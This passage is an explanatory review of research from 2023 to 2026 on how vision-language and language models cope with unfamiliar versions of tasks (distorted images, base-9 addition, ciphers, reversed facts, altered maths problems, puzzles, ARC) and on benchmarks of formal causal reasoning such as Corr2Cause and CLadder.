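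Lin and colleagues selected hard objects from existing collections of everyday and street photographs. They used CLIP and a similar model to score how well each object's name fitted the picture, and counted an object as hard if both models gave it a low score. Such objects are often in the background or have an unusual shape. They then asked ten vision-language models whether each object was present and whether it was absent, so that a model could not score well by always answering yes. GPT-4o answered 92.0% of the questions correctly on ordinary examples and 65.1% on the hard set, where guessing would give 50%. Google's Gemini fell from 91.1% to 63.5%.

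These drops are larger than the one on ImageNetV2, but they don't show how much accuracy the models would lose on pictures from a new source. Both sets came from the same collections, and Lin and colleagues selected the hard objects because two models had trouble with them. ImageNet-A was similarly made up of images that ResNet-50 got wrong. Some of the failures also depended on the prompt. Asking Gemini to work step by step raised its score on the hard set to 73.5%, but the same instruction lowered GPT-4o's score on ordinary examples from 92.0% to 78.1%.

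Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, applied 133 distortions to pictures from two existing tests. On the test that depends more on the picture, most mild distortions lowered the accuracy of their nine main models by a point or less, but a few lowered it far more. How bad a picture looked to a person was a poor guide to the loss of accuracy. Severe darkening lowered average accuracy by only 1.6 points, while mild glass blur, which slightly displaces small parts of the picture, lowered it by 8.1 points. Each model's worst distortion lowered its accuracy by between 26 and 34 points, usually because it resampled or warped the picture.

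The point drops understate these losses, because the models can answer some questions without the picture. Qwen3-VL-8B, an open Chinese model, scored 90.2% with the pictures and 42.0% without them. The most damaging distortion lowered its score by 30.2 points, or 63% of the 48.2 points it gained from seeing the pictures. An app that resizes photographs badly before sending them to the model could cause a similar loss without anyone noticing.

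In *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026), Sun, Zhan and colleagues added something true but irrelevant to each picture, such as an extra label on a chart, and left the original content intact. People checked that the right answer to each of the 506 questions had not changed. GPT-5 lost 3.6 points and GPT-4o lost 7.5. The open model Qwen2.5-VL lost 6.3 points, and five versions of it with additional training in reasoning lost more, between 8.1 and 12.8. The models' written answers often treated the added item as evidence.

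| Change to the pictures | Model | Percentage points lost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-to-recognise objects | Gemini | 27.6 | Lin and colleagues |
| Hard-to-recognise objects | GPT-4o | 26.8 | Lin and colleagues |
| Worst of 133 distortions | Nine open models | 26 to 34 | Saxena and colleagues |
| Inverted colours | Nine open models, average | 10.1 | Saxena and colleagues |
| Mild glass blur | Nine open models, average | 8.1 | Saxena and colleagues |
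| Severe darkening | Nine open models, average | 1.6 | Saxena and colleagues |
| Irrelevant item added | GPT-4o | 7.5 | Sun and colleagues |
| Irrelevant item added | Qwen3-VL-8B, reasoning version | 4.0 | Sun and colleagues |
| Irrelevant item added | GPT-5 | 3.6 | Sun and colleagues |

The newest commercial model in the table, GPT-5, was released in August 2025, so the scores of the best models of late 2026 may drop less. Irrelevant items lowered GPT-5's score about half as much as GPT-4o's, which is some evidence of progress. Nobody has yet run the leading models through all three tests. None of the tests uses data from a new hospital, where a high score on familiar data has been the least reliable guide to performance.

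## Language models on unfamiliar versions of familiar tasks, 2023 to 2026

It is hard to tell which questions are new to a language model trained on much of the internet, much harder than recognizing that a scan from a new hospital is new to an X-ray model. From 2023, several research groups got round this problem by taking tasks that language models did well and changing one rule, while trying to keep the difficulty the same. A model that has learned a general method should do about equally well on both versions, while one that relies on remembered answers should do worse on the altered one.

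### Base-9 sums and a rearranged chessboard

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) describes a task as a function $f_w(x)$, where $x$ is the question and $w$ is the set of background rules that people normally take for granted. An ordinary test varies $x$ and keeps $w$ fixed. Wu and colleagues changed $w$ and stated the new rules in the prompt. This resembles concept shift, since the same question now has a different right answer, but here the prompt gives the model the information it needs to adapt.

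One of their 11 tasks was adding two-digit numbers. People normally count in base 10, where 47 + 35 = 82. In base 9 the digits run from 0 to 8, and each column is worth nine times the column to its right. In the right-hand column, 7 + 5 makes twelve, which is one nine and three units, so one writes 3 and carries 1. In the left-hand column, 4 + 3 + 1 = 8. The answer is 83, as a conversion to ordinary numbers confirms:

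$$47_9+35_9=(4\cdot 9+7)+(3\cdot 9+5)=43+32=75=8\cdot 9+3=83_9$$

Addition works the same way in both bases, but GPT-4 got 98.2% of the sums right in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9. Wu and colleagues also checked that the model could follow the new rule by asking it an easier question, such as which number comes next in base 9. The table gives GPT-4's results on this task and three others when it was prompted to work step by step.

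| Task | Altered rule | Usual version | Altered version | Check on the altered rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Working out what a program prints | Lists count from 1, not 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Placing objects by compass direction | Map turned by 180 degrees | 98.0% | 9.0% | 100% |

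When the starting positions of some chess pieces were changed, GPT-4 could correctly say where the pieces now stood, but it did little better than guessing at whether an opening was legal. Half of the openings were legal, so guessing would have been right about 50% of the time.

Greater difficulty does not explain these results well. GPT-4 scored 60.2% in base 8 and 74.0% in base 16, which programmers use, but 38.6% in base 9 and 56.5% in base 11, which hardly anyone uses. There are only 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers, so a model could have seen most of the base-10 sums in training. There are far too many pairs of four-digit numbers for that, but GPT-4 still scored 83.4% on them in base 10 and only 14.6% in base 9.

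However, GPT-4 did much better when the prompt included 16 worked examples. It got 88.4% of the two-digit base-9 sums right, against 99.9% in base 10. The gap shrank from about 60 percentage points to 12 with no change to the model's parameters. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum, and that GPT-4 did some of each. The improvement suggests that it also had more general skill than it used without the examples.

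### Ciphers and likely sentences

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) looked for the cause in how language models are trained. Because the models learn by predicting the next word of internet text, the researchers expected them to do better when a task or its correct answer is common in that text, even if a simple rule fully determines the answer.

A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so with a shift of one, "cat" becomes "dbu". GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of one, 76% with a shift of three, which Julius Caesar used, and about half with a shift of 13, which people use to hide spoilers in online forums. It got less than 3% right with every other shift, including 2% with a shift of two. Someone who can undo shifts of one and three can also undo a shift of two, so GPT-4 had evidently not learned the general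 rule in a form it could apply.

The sentence itself also mattered. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences from a news site. It decoded only 13% after the researchers had replaced some of the words with unlikely ones of the same length and shuffled the order. McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{input})\;\propto\;P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\,P(\text{output})$$

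Only one sentence fits the coded letters, so the first factor on the right should determine the answer. But a model estimates that factor imperfectly, so the second factor, how likely the sentence is in ordinary text, also influences the answer. Suppose the model's estimate of the first factor is 20 times as high for the right sentence as for a wrong one, but the wrong sentence is 100 times as likely in ordinary text. The model will then rate the wrong sentence as 5 times more probable than the right one. GPT-4's mistakes fit this account. In one test the right answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", and GPT-4 gave "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet".

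GPT-4 put 80% of word lists into alphabetical order correctly but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order, a task that web pages mention about 150 times less often. It sorted numbers about equally well in ascending and descending order, which web pages mention about equally often, so sorting backwards is not hard for the model in itself.

The researchers used simple prompts and claimed only that some tasks are harder than others for these models, not that the models cannot do them. A year later they repeated part of the study with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and found large gains on rare tasks (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*). For example, o1-preview could form a word from the second letters of a list of words 99.9% of the time, compared with 3% for GPT-4. On the cipher, o1-preview still did better with likely sentences.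 Its accuracy ranged from 92% for the most likely to 47% for the least likely, a gap at least as wide as GPT-4's. However, its worst result was nearly as good as GPT-4's best, and o1-preview is now more than two years old.

### Facts learned in one direction

A fact can also be familiar in one order and unfamiliar in the other. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, with ten tries at each question, and it succeeded 79% of the time. They then took the parent-child pairs it had supplied, gave it the parents' names and asked for the children, again with ten tries each. It identified the child in only 33% of cases. For instance, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but could not name him as her son. Because the second test used only pairs from GPT-4's own answers, the difference between 79% and 33%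 understates the contrast.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each fact appears in GPT-4's training data, so Berglund and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on invented facts. After training on sentences that put a description before a name, the model gave the correct name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the correct description from the name 0.1% of the time. When the training sentences put the name first, the model, given the description, assigned the correct name no higher probability than a randomly chosen one.

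Models can infer "B is A" when "A is B" is in the prompt, so the problem lies in how they learn facts. Berglund and colleagues suggest that training on "A is B" adjusts the parameters to predict B after A, without rewarding the prediction of A after B. Later work supports the idea that the training method matters. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which was trained with a different objective from Meta's Llama, got about 80% right on a reversal task where Llama got 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact, which greatly improved performance on reversed facts.

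Famous facts appear on the internet in both orders, so the weakness should mainly affect obscure ones. A model that can search the web can also add an obscure fact to its prompt, and it can easily reverse a fact that is there.

### The layout of a question

Even formatting changes that preserve a prompt's meaning can change a language model's accuracy. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the formatting of prompts and found that the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model, differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. This was the most extreme case they found, but larger models and models trained to follow instructions were also sensitive to formatting.

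A format that worked well for one model often worked poorly for another. A test that uses one fixed format can therefore rank two models in the wrong order, and a developer can try several formats to find one that makes its model look better. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), a survey of work up to early 2026, still lists the order and wording of information among the common causes of error. It also reports that small changes to stories about what other people believe can cause similar errors.

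### School mathematics with new numbers

GSM8K is a popular set of primary-school maths word problems. Its questions and answers have been public since 2021, so high scores may partly reflect contamination of the training data. For *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers. They also made harder versions with one or two extra conditions, and a set with an added remark that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer.

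In one problem with an irrelevant detail added, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
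| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues took the results as evidence that language models match patterns rather than reason formally. The second column of figures weakly supports this. With only 100 original questions, a score of 90% has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so small drops could be due to chance. Most of the 25 models did better on the originals, but they all answered the same 100 questions, which may have been slightly easier than their variants. Ivanova and colleagues argued that a more suitable statistical test finds no significant drop. Mirzadeh and colleagues defend their own test but concede that the drops are not significant under their critics' assumptions.

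The irrelevant remarks lowered scores by far more than chance could explain. GPT-4o scored about 32 points lower than it had on the altered questions without them. This drop is harder to interpret, because school exercises rarely contain useless information, and a pupil might also assume that a remark is there for a reason. But o1-preview did misread one question. The task was to find what a customer should pay now, and the irrelevant remark was that prices had been 10% lower last year "due to inflation". The model calculated the cost at last year's prices.

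The better models were less affected. The remarks cost o1-preview about 15 points, roughly half of GPT-4o's loss.

### Coding problems from before and after the cutoff

Researchers can also find unfamiliar questions by using ones written after the cutoff date of a model's training data. Horace He's observation about GPT-4 and Codeforces rested on 20 problems. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) extended it to 6,738 results from before the cutoff and 1,378 from after it. How often a problem appeared on GitHub, where programmers share code, helped predict whether GPT-4 would solve it, but this relationship changed significantly at the cutoff. On Project Euler, a site of mathematical programming puzzles, neither GPT-4 nor GPT-3.5 solved any problem published after the cutoff.

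Later models also did worse on newer problems. According to *Perish or Flourish?* (2026), GPT-4o's success rate on programming problems in Java fell from 52.0% for those published before its training cutoff to 32.8% for those published after it. In Scala, it fell from 35.8% to 21.6%. The model's scores stayed about the same in OCaml and Haskell, which have much less code online. This suggests that the newer problems weren't simply harder, although the OCaml and Haskell scores were already low and had less room to fall.

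This method is becoming harder to use. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports cutoffs as late as June 2026 for current models, which leaves only a few months of newer problems, and several Chinese developers state no cutoff at all. It also describes a test for memorised benchmarks that doesn't depend on cutoff dates. In this test, models given only the text of a bug report could name the faulty file in up to 76% of SWE-bench Verified problems, but in at most 53% of problems from other software projects.

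### The dispute over longer puzzles

In June 2025 a group at Apple, including several of the GSM-Symbolic researchers, lengthened familiar puzzles without changing their rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with $n$ disks takes at least $2^n-1$ moves, which is 7 for three disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

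Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave this puzzle and three others to reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models did better than ordinary language models on puzzles of medium length, but their accuracy fell to zero on long ones. As the puzzles approached the length at which accuracy reached zero, the models also wrote less reasoning, though they were far from their output limit. Many news outlets reported the study, and some critics of AI took it as proof that these models do not reason.

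A quick reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), argued that the models could solve the puzzle but failed at writing out long lists of moves. Several models succeeded nearly every time when asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks. This shows they knew the method, but the internet contains many such programs, so a model could also recite one from memory. A length limit also doesn't explain the failures at eight to ten disks, because even at ten tokens (words or word fragments) per move, a ten-disk solution takes about 10,000 tokens, and the models could use 64,000.

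A better explanation for part of the collapse is that one wrong move ruins a whole solution. If a model gets each move right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it completes the puzzle with probability

$$p^{\,2^n-1}$$

If a model makes each move correctly with an independent probability of $p=0.999$, its chance of completing the shortest Tower of Hanoi solution without an error is 77% for eight disks, 36% for ten and 2% for twelve. Accuracy can therefore collapse even if the model is no worse at any single move. This does not explain why the models wrote less reasoning on the longest puzzles.

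Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They kept each answer short by asking for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse and often moved the same disks back and forth endlessly.

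The reported failure on the other puzzle came from a mistake in the original study. In this puzzle, pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat, under rules about who may be left with whom. Shojaee and colleagues had used a boat for three with six or more pairs, which has no solution. On solvable versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat for four, and had most trouble with four or five pairs in a boat for three. Difficulty depended much more on how few routes led to a solution than on the number of moves. Of the two best-known failures, therefore, only the first held up for models of mid-2025.

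### Whether people would do as badly

People also find unfamiliar versions harder. Most adults would add more slowly in base 9, and few could write out 1,023 moves without a slip. The alphabet is harder to recite backwards than forwards. Berglund and colleagues cite experiments in which people recalled lists less well in reverse, but they know of no case in which people fail as completely as GPT-3 did.

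Wu and colleagues reply that people may do worse under time pressure but can work out the altered version given enough time. This is plausible, but they did not test it. By the same reasoning, a fair test should also give models time to work, and o1-preview's success with second letters shows how much this can help. Wu and colleagues add that a model that has learned addition should be able to do it in any base, regardless of how well people do.

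Human scores on mathematics contests can help show whether newer problems are harder than older ones. Shojaee and colleagues note that people scored higher on the 2025 AIME, an American contest for strong school students, than on the 2024 AIME, while models scored lower. So the newer problems were probably no harder, and the models may have seen the older ones in training. The comparison is not exact, because different students enter each year.

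### ARC, a test built to be new

In 2019, the researcher François Chollet introduced a more direct test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require almost no knowledge, and each has its own rule, so remembered answers should help little.

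In 2023 Melanie Mitchell and colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute built ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles grouped by ideas such as "inside and outside". Several puzzles tested each idea, so a solver could not do well through one lucky guess. People solved most of the puzzles and GPT-4 solved far fewer, one of the clearest cases of a human advantage on unfamiliar problems.

That advantage has since disappeared on the original kind of puzzle. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in May 2025. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026, according to ARC Prize, which runs the tests. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the result in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

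ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small interactive environments, similar to video games, that come without instructions. The player must learn by trial what the actions do and what the goal is. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, but the best models scored under 1%. Eight months later, ARC Prize verified two very different scores for each of OpenAI's new models.

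| Model | Standard setup | Cost | Adapted setup | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | $24,200 | 100% | $4,100 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 54.9% | $5,500 | 98.2% | $1,500 |

The setup is the software that connects a model to the test. It can determine how the model receives each new state of a game and how much of its earlier play it can review. The version adapted for OpenAI's models raised Astra's score by 30 points and Sol's by 43, and reduced the cost of both runs by more than two thirds. The score therefore depends on both the model and the software, much as GPT-4's base-9 score depended on whether the prompt included worked examples.

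The standard setup is better for comparing companies. On that setup, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is ahead of Astra with 79%, according to another of Mowshowitz's posts. The adapted setup better shows what a model can do with suitable software, as long as the software contains no hints about the games.

The rise from under 1% to 100% shows that models can now learn the rules of games they have not played before. It is less clear how well they would do on another kind of test, because developers had eight months to prepare for this one and could train their models on similar games. The first scores on a new format, before developers have had time to prepare for it, would be better evidence.

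## Tests of formal causal reasoning, 2023 to 2026

Everyday questions are a poor test of the claim that machine learning can only find correlations, because a language model can learn that smoking causes cancer by reading that sentence. So from 2023, researchers wrote questions about arbitrary or invented variables that can be answered by applying the formal rules of causal inference to stated facts. GPT-4 did little better than chance on one such test, Corr2Cause. Reasoning models now score above 90% on another, CLadder, but researchers disagree about whether the models apply the rules or recognise patterns in the questions.

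### The ladder of causation

Judea Pearl's ladder of causation has three rungs. The first is association, such as P(recovery | treated), and the second is intervention, such as P(recovery | do(treated)). The third is the counterfactual, which concerns what would have happened otherwise, such as whether a patient who took the treatment and recovered would have recovered without it.

To get from the first rung to the second, one needs assumptions about what affects what. A causal graph states them by drawing an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects, with no chain of arrows leading back to where it started. Each variable $V_i$ then has an equation that computes it from its direct causes, $\text{Pa}_i$, and from chance factors, $U_i$:

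$$V_i=f_i(\text{Pa}_i,\,U_i)$$

The operation do(X = x) replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves the other equations unchanged. On the graph, this deletes every arrow that points into X. A randomised trial does the same thing physically by using a coin flip to assign the treatment.

### A treatment that looks harmful

Suppose a hospital has 100 patients, half of them severely ill. Doctors treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones.

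| Patients | Recovered with treatment | Recovered without treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 20 of 40 (50%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Mild | 9 of 10 (90%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |
| All | 29 of 50 (58%) | 36 of 50 (72%) |

The treated patients recovered less often than the untreated ones, 58% against 72%, but the treatment raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points in both groups. It looks harmful only because doctors gave it mostly to people who were less likely to recover anyway.

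Severity affects both treatment and recovery, so the graph contains the path treatment ← severity → recovery. Pearl calls this a back-door path, because it enters the treatment through an arrow pointing into it. Back-door adjustment removes its influence. Write X for treatment, Y for recovery and Z for severity. One takes the recovery rate at each level of severity and averages the rates by how common each level is among all patients:

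$$P(Y\mid do(X=x))=\sum_z P(Y\mid X=x,\,Z=z)\,P(Z=z)$$

The recovery rate would be 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% = 70% if everyone were treated and 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 80% = 60% if no one were, so the average treatment effect is +10 percentage points. The raw recovery rate among treated patients is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58%, because 80% of them were severe cases.

Adjusting for more variables isn't always better. If the treatment works by lowering blood pressure, comparing only patients with the same blood pressure afterwards hides part of its benefit. Adjusting for a common effect of two variables, known as a collider, can create a correlation where there was none. Suppose a hospital admits only people with flu or a broken leg, and the two are unrelated in the town. Any patient there without a broken leg must have flu, so the two are correlated inside the hospital. The back-door criterion therefore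 requires a set of variables that blocks every back-door path and includes no effects of the treatment. Without data on severity, no calculation from the hospital records could give the 70% and 60%, and the right answer would be that the data are insufficient.

Counterfactuals about one patient need still more information. Among the severe patients, 50% recover with treatment and 40% without. If the treatment never harms anyone, 10% of them recover only because of it, which is one in five of those who recover with it. But the recovery rates would be the same if the treatment saved 50% and harmed another 40%, and then nobody who recovers with it would have recovered without it. Even a perfect trial cannot distinguish these cases, because nobody sees the same patient both treated and untreated. Some averages need less information. For example, without treatment, 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 80% = 48%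 of the 50 treated patients would have recovered, instead of 58%.

### Corr2Cause: from correlations to a graph

In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested whether language models can work out what a set of correlations implies about the causal graph, which was given in the hospital example. Their program listed every distinct causal graph with two to six variables and worked out which variables each graph makes independent of each other. It then grouped the graphs that imply the same pattern of independence, since the pattern cannot distinguish between them. Each question states one pattern and proposes a causal relation, such as "A directly causes B". The relation counts as valid only if it holds in every graph that implies that pattern. The dataset, Corr2Cause, has more than 200,000 questions.

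For example, suppose A and B each correlate with C but are independent of each other, and no other variables exist. If A affected B through C, or if C affected both, A and B would be correlated. A and B must therefore both cause C, so the claim "A directly causes C" is valid. If the only given fact is that A correlates with B, either could be the cause, so "A directly causes B" is invalid.

Only about 15% of the proposed relations in the test set are valid, so a model that always answers "no" is right 85% of the time. Jin and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of valid relations the model accepts):

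$$F_1=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

GPT-4 had an F1 of 29.1, against 20.4 for the study's random guesses. Random guessing is a weak baseline here, because answering "yes" to every question scores 26.4, and one version of GPT-3 did this. GPT-4 rejected every valid claim that one variable directly causes another. It accepted every valid claim about a common cause, but also so many invalid ones that only 11.5% of its "yes" answers to those questions were right.

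The prompt allowed only a one-word answer, so GPT-4 could not write out its reasoning. When Jin and colleagues gave the cheaper GPT-3.5 two examples and told it to think step by step, its F1 score rose only from 21.7 to 25.4.

They also trained smaller models on the questions. The best reached an F1 of 94.7, which fell to 55.5 when they reworded the proposed relations and to 67.9 when they renamed the variables from A, B, C to Z, Y, X. The original wording contained shortcuts. For instance, relations with the phrase "a cause for" were more often invalid.

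#### Giving the model the method

Statisticians already have a procedure for such problems, the PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. It connects every pair of variables with a line, then removes the line between any two that are independent, either outright or when certain other variables are held fixed. In the example above, this leaves A–C–B. C was not among the variables held fixed to make A and B independent, so both arrows must point to C. If pointing a remaining line one way would create a loop or a new collider, the algorithm points it the other way. The last step is to check whether the proposed relation holds in every graph that remains.

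In *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation* (2024), Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues turned each step into a separate question and fed each answer into the next question. Five models improved, and the results held up when the researchers renamed variables or reworded questions. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar did something similar with reasoning models in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (2025).

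| Model and prompt | F1 | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" to every question | 26.4 | 15.2% | Jin and colleagues |
| GPT-4, one-word answer | 29.1 | 64.6% | Jin and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1, method in one prompt | 64.6 | 86.0% | Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar |
| DeepSeek-R1, four prompts in turn | 79.8 | 93.3% | Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar |
| o3-mini, method in one prompt | 66.3 | 90.1% | Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar |
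| o3-mini, four prompts in turn | 83.8 | 95.3% | Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar |

The rise from 29 to 84 reflects both better models and much more help, since GPT-4 had to find the method itself. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CausalEval*, measured only 60.6% accuracy for o3-mini on Corr2Cause without spelling out the algorithm. The two studies may have used different samples of questions, so the gap between their results doesn't cleanly measure how much the instructions helped. Still, these models were evidently much more reliable at following a formal causal procedure than at choosing one.

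### CLadder and its ten types of question

CLadder, also from 2023 and led by Jin, covers all three rungs and includes arithmetic. According to *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), each question combines a causal graph of yes-or-no variables, a query, a program that computes the right answer, and a template that turns everything into English. The program can produce unlimited new questions, which was meant to prevent contamination.

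*Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, October 2026) used the program to generate 9,866 new questions. The table describes the ten question types, using the hospital example where it fits, and gives some of the results. Every question has a yes-or-no answer, so guessing gets about 50% right.

| Type | What it asks | GPT-4 | GPT-5.5 with reasoning | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
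| Marginal probability | Are patients more likely to recover than not? | 62.9% | 98.9% | 93.8% |
| Correlation | Do treated patients recover more often? | 63.2% | 94.2% | 90.4% |
| Explaining away | Among cases with the same effect, does one cause make another less likely? | 72.8% | 98.3% | 92.2% |
| Collider bias | Does a correlation among such cases mean that one cause affects the other? | 62.5% | 94.5% | 100.0% |
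| Back-door adjustment | Should one compare patients within each level of severity? | 37.8% | 92.4% | 62.2% |
| Average treatment effect | Would treating everyone increase recovery? | 98.5% | 99.6% | 96.8% |
| Effect on the treated | Would the treated patients have done worse without it? | 74.3% | 88.6% | 99.0% |
| Natural direct effect | Does treatment help apart from its effect on, say, sleep? | 69.5% | 89.6% | 81.2% |
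| Natural indirect effect | Does treatment help through its effect on sleep? | 63.9% | 93.3% | 81.5% |
| Deterministic counterfactual | Under fixed rules, would Y have happened without X? | 67.1% | 94.0% | 48.6% |
| All questions | | 71.0% | 94.7% | 86.8% |

In the two "natural effect" questions, sleep is a mediator, a step between treatment and recovery. According to *Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), the direct effect is the change in the outcome when the treatment changes but the mediator stays in its natural state. The indirect effect is the change that comes through the mediator.

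Researchers do not fully agree on which rung each type belongs to. Clarke and colleagues put the effect of treatment on the treated on the second rung, while *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) puts it on the third because it concerns what would have happened to treated people without the treatment.

GPT-4 scored 71.0% overall, well above chance. It did best on average treatment effects, getting nearly every one right, and worst on whether to adjust for a confounder, where it did no better than guessing. The second result rests on only 74 questions. A model that calculated treatment effects with the back-door formula should also be able to determine when the formula applies, so GPT-4 probably reached most of its treatment effect answers in a simpler way.

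#### The step-by-step prompt

CLadder also introduced a prompt called CausalCoT, which leads a model through six steps: extracting the causal graph, identifying the type of question, writing it in formal notation, collecting the relevant numbers, deriving the formula and calculating the answer. In tests by Yu and colleagues, GPT-4o answered 61% of CLadder questions correctly with a plain prompt, 69% when told to think step by step, and 75% with CausalCoT. They used only 100 questions, so each figure has a standard error of more than 4 points. The weaker GPT-3.5 scored 45% with CausalCoT and 52.4% without it.

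Reasoning models did better without any special prompt. In the same study, o1 scored 89% on these formal questions, DeepSeek-R1 92% and o3-mini 92.2%, close to the 94.8% reported for people. On everyday cause-and-effect questions, however, the reasoning models were no better than ordinary ones.

### What a random forest can do

All three reasoning models that Clarke and colleagues tested scored above 90% on the new questions. But a random forest (last column of the table), after training on part of the questions, got 86.8% of the rest right, more than GPT-5.6 Sol scored without reasoning (84.4%). A random forest is a much older and simpler method in which many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no splits, vote on the answer. This one did not have the causal graph. It used only surface features, such as the length of the question, the first, second and last probabilities in it, how these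 compared in size, and whether it contained words or phrases such as "increase" or "instead of".

The forest did well because CLadder's program leaves patterns in its questions. Many questions about average treatment effects have this form:

$$P(Y=1\mid X=0)=p_1,\quad P(Y=1\mid X=1)=p_2.\quad\text{Does } do(X=1)\text{ make } Y=1 \text{ more likely?}$$

One can answer "yes" if $p_2$ is larger than $p_1$ and "no" otherwise, and the reverse if the question says "less likely". This rule gets nearly all the questions of this type right, including some that list as many as seven probabilities. It works almost as well for questions about the effect on the treated.

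Comparing the two numbers is correct when there is no back-door path, because P(Y | X) and P(Y | do(X)) are then equal. It gives the wrong answer in the hospital example, where the first two numbers would be recovery rates of 72% without treatment and 58% with it. By this rule, treatment would lower the recovery rate, but treatment actually raises it from 60% to 70%.

If the question began with the mild patients instead, the first two numbers would be 80% and 90%, and the rule would give the right answer, but only by luck. If the treatment cut the recovery rate of severe patients from 40% to 10%, treating everyone would lower the overall rate from 60% to 50%, but the first two numbers would still be 80% and 90%. A good test of causal reasoning needs many cases like this, where the easy comparison and the correct calculation give different answers.

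The collider questions follow an even simpler pattern. The right answer is always "no" if the question asks whether one cause affects the other, and always "yes" if it asks whether it does *not*. The program calculates a correlation and includes it in the question, but never uses it to determine the answer. The forest therefore got all of these questions right.

### Questions with the essential facts removed

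To find out whether models that scored well on a flawed test could still be reasoning correctly, Clarke and colleagues deleted parts of the questions. Removing the causal graph, the background conditions or both lowered the accuracy of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 points, although it left the questions without a single definite answer. When the researchers then removed the first probability, the second, or all of them, accuracy fell further but stayed 11 to 21 points above the 50% expected from guessing.

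The first result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a reader can guess the graph from the names "treatment", "severity" and "recovery". A reader can also infer it from the list of probabilities, since nobody would supply recovery rates at each level of severity unless severity mattered.

The second result is more troubling, but it also has innocent explanations. About 15% of the 9,866 questions concern collider bias, back-door adjustment or deterministic counterfactuals, and their answers do not depend on probabilities. A model that got all of these right and guessed on the rest would score 57%. If the reported averages include these types, they could account for up to 7 of the 11 to 21 points. General knowledge could account for more, since a model may guess that a treatment helps. A person who reasons correctly from complete information will also make an educated guess when some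 is missing. The deletions therefore show that models can answer many questions correctly without reasoning from all the facts, but not that they do so when they have them.

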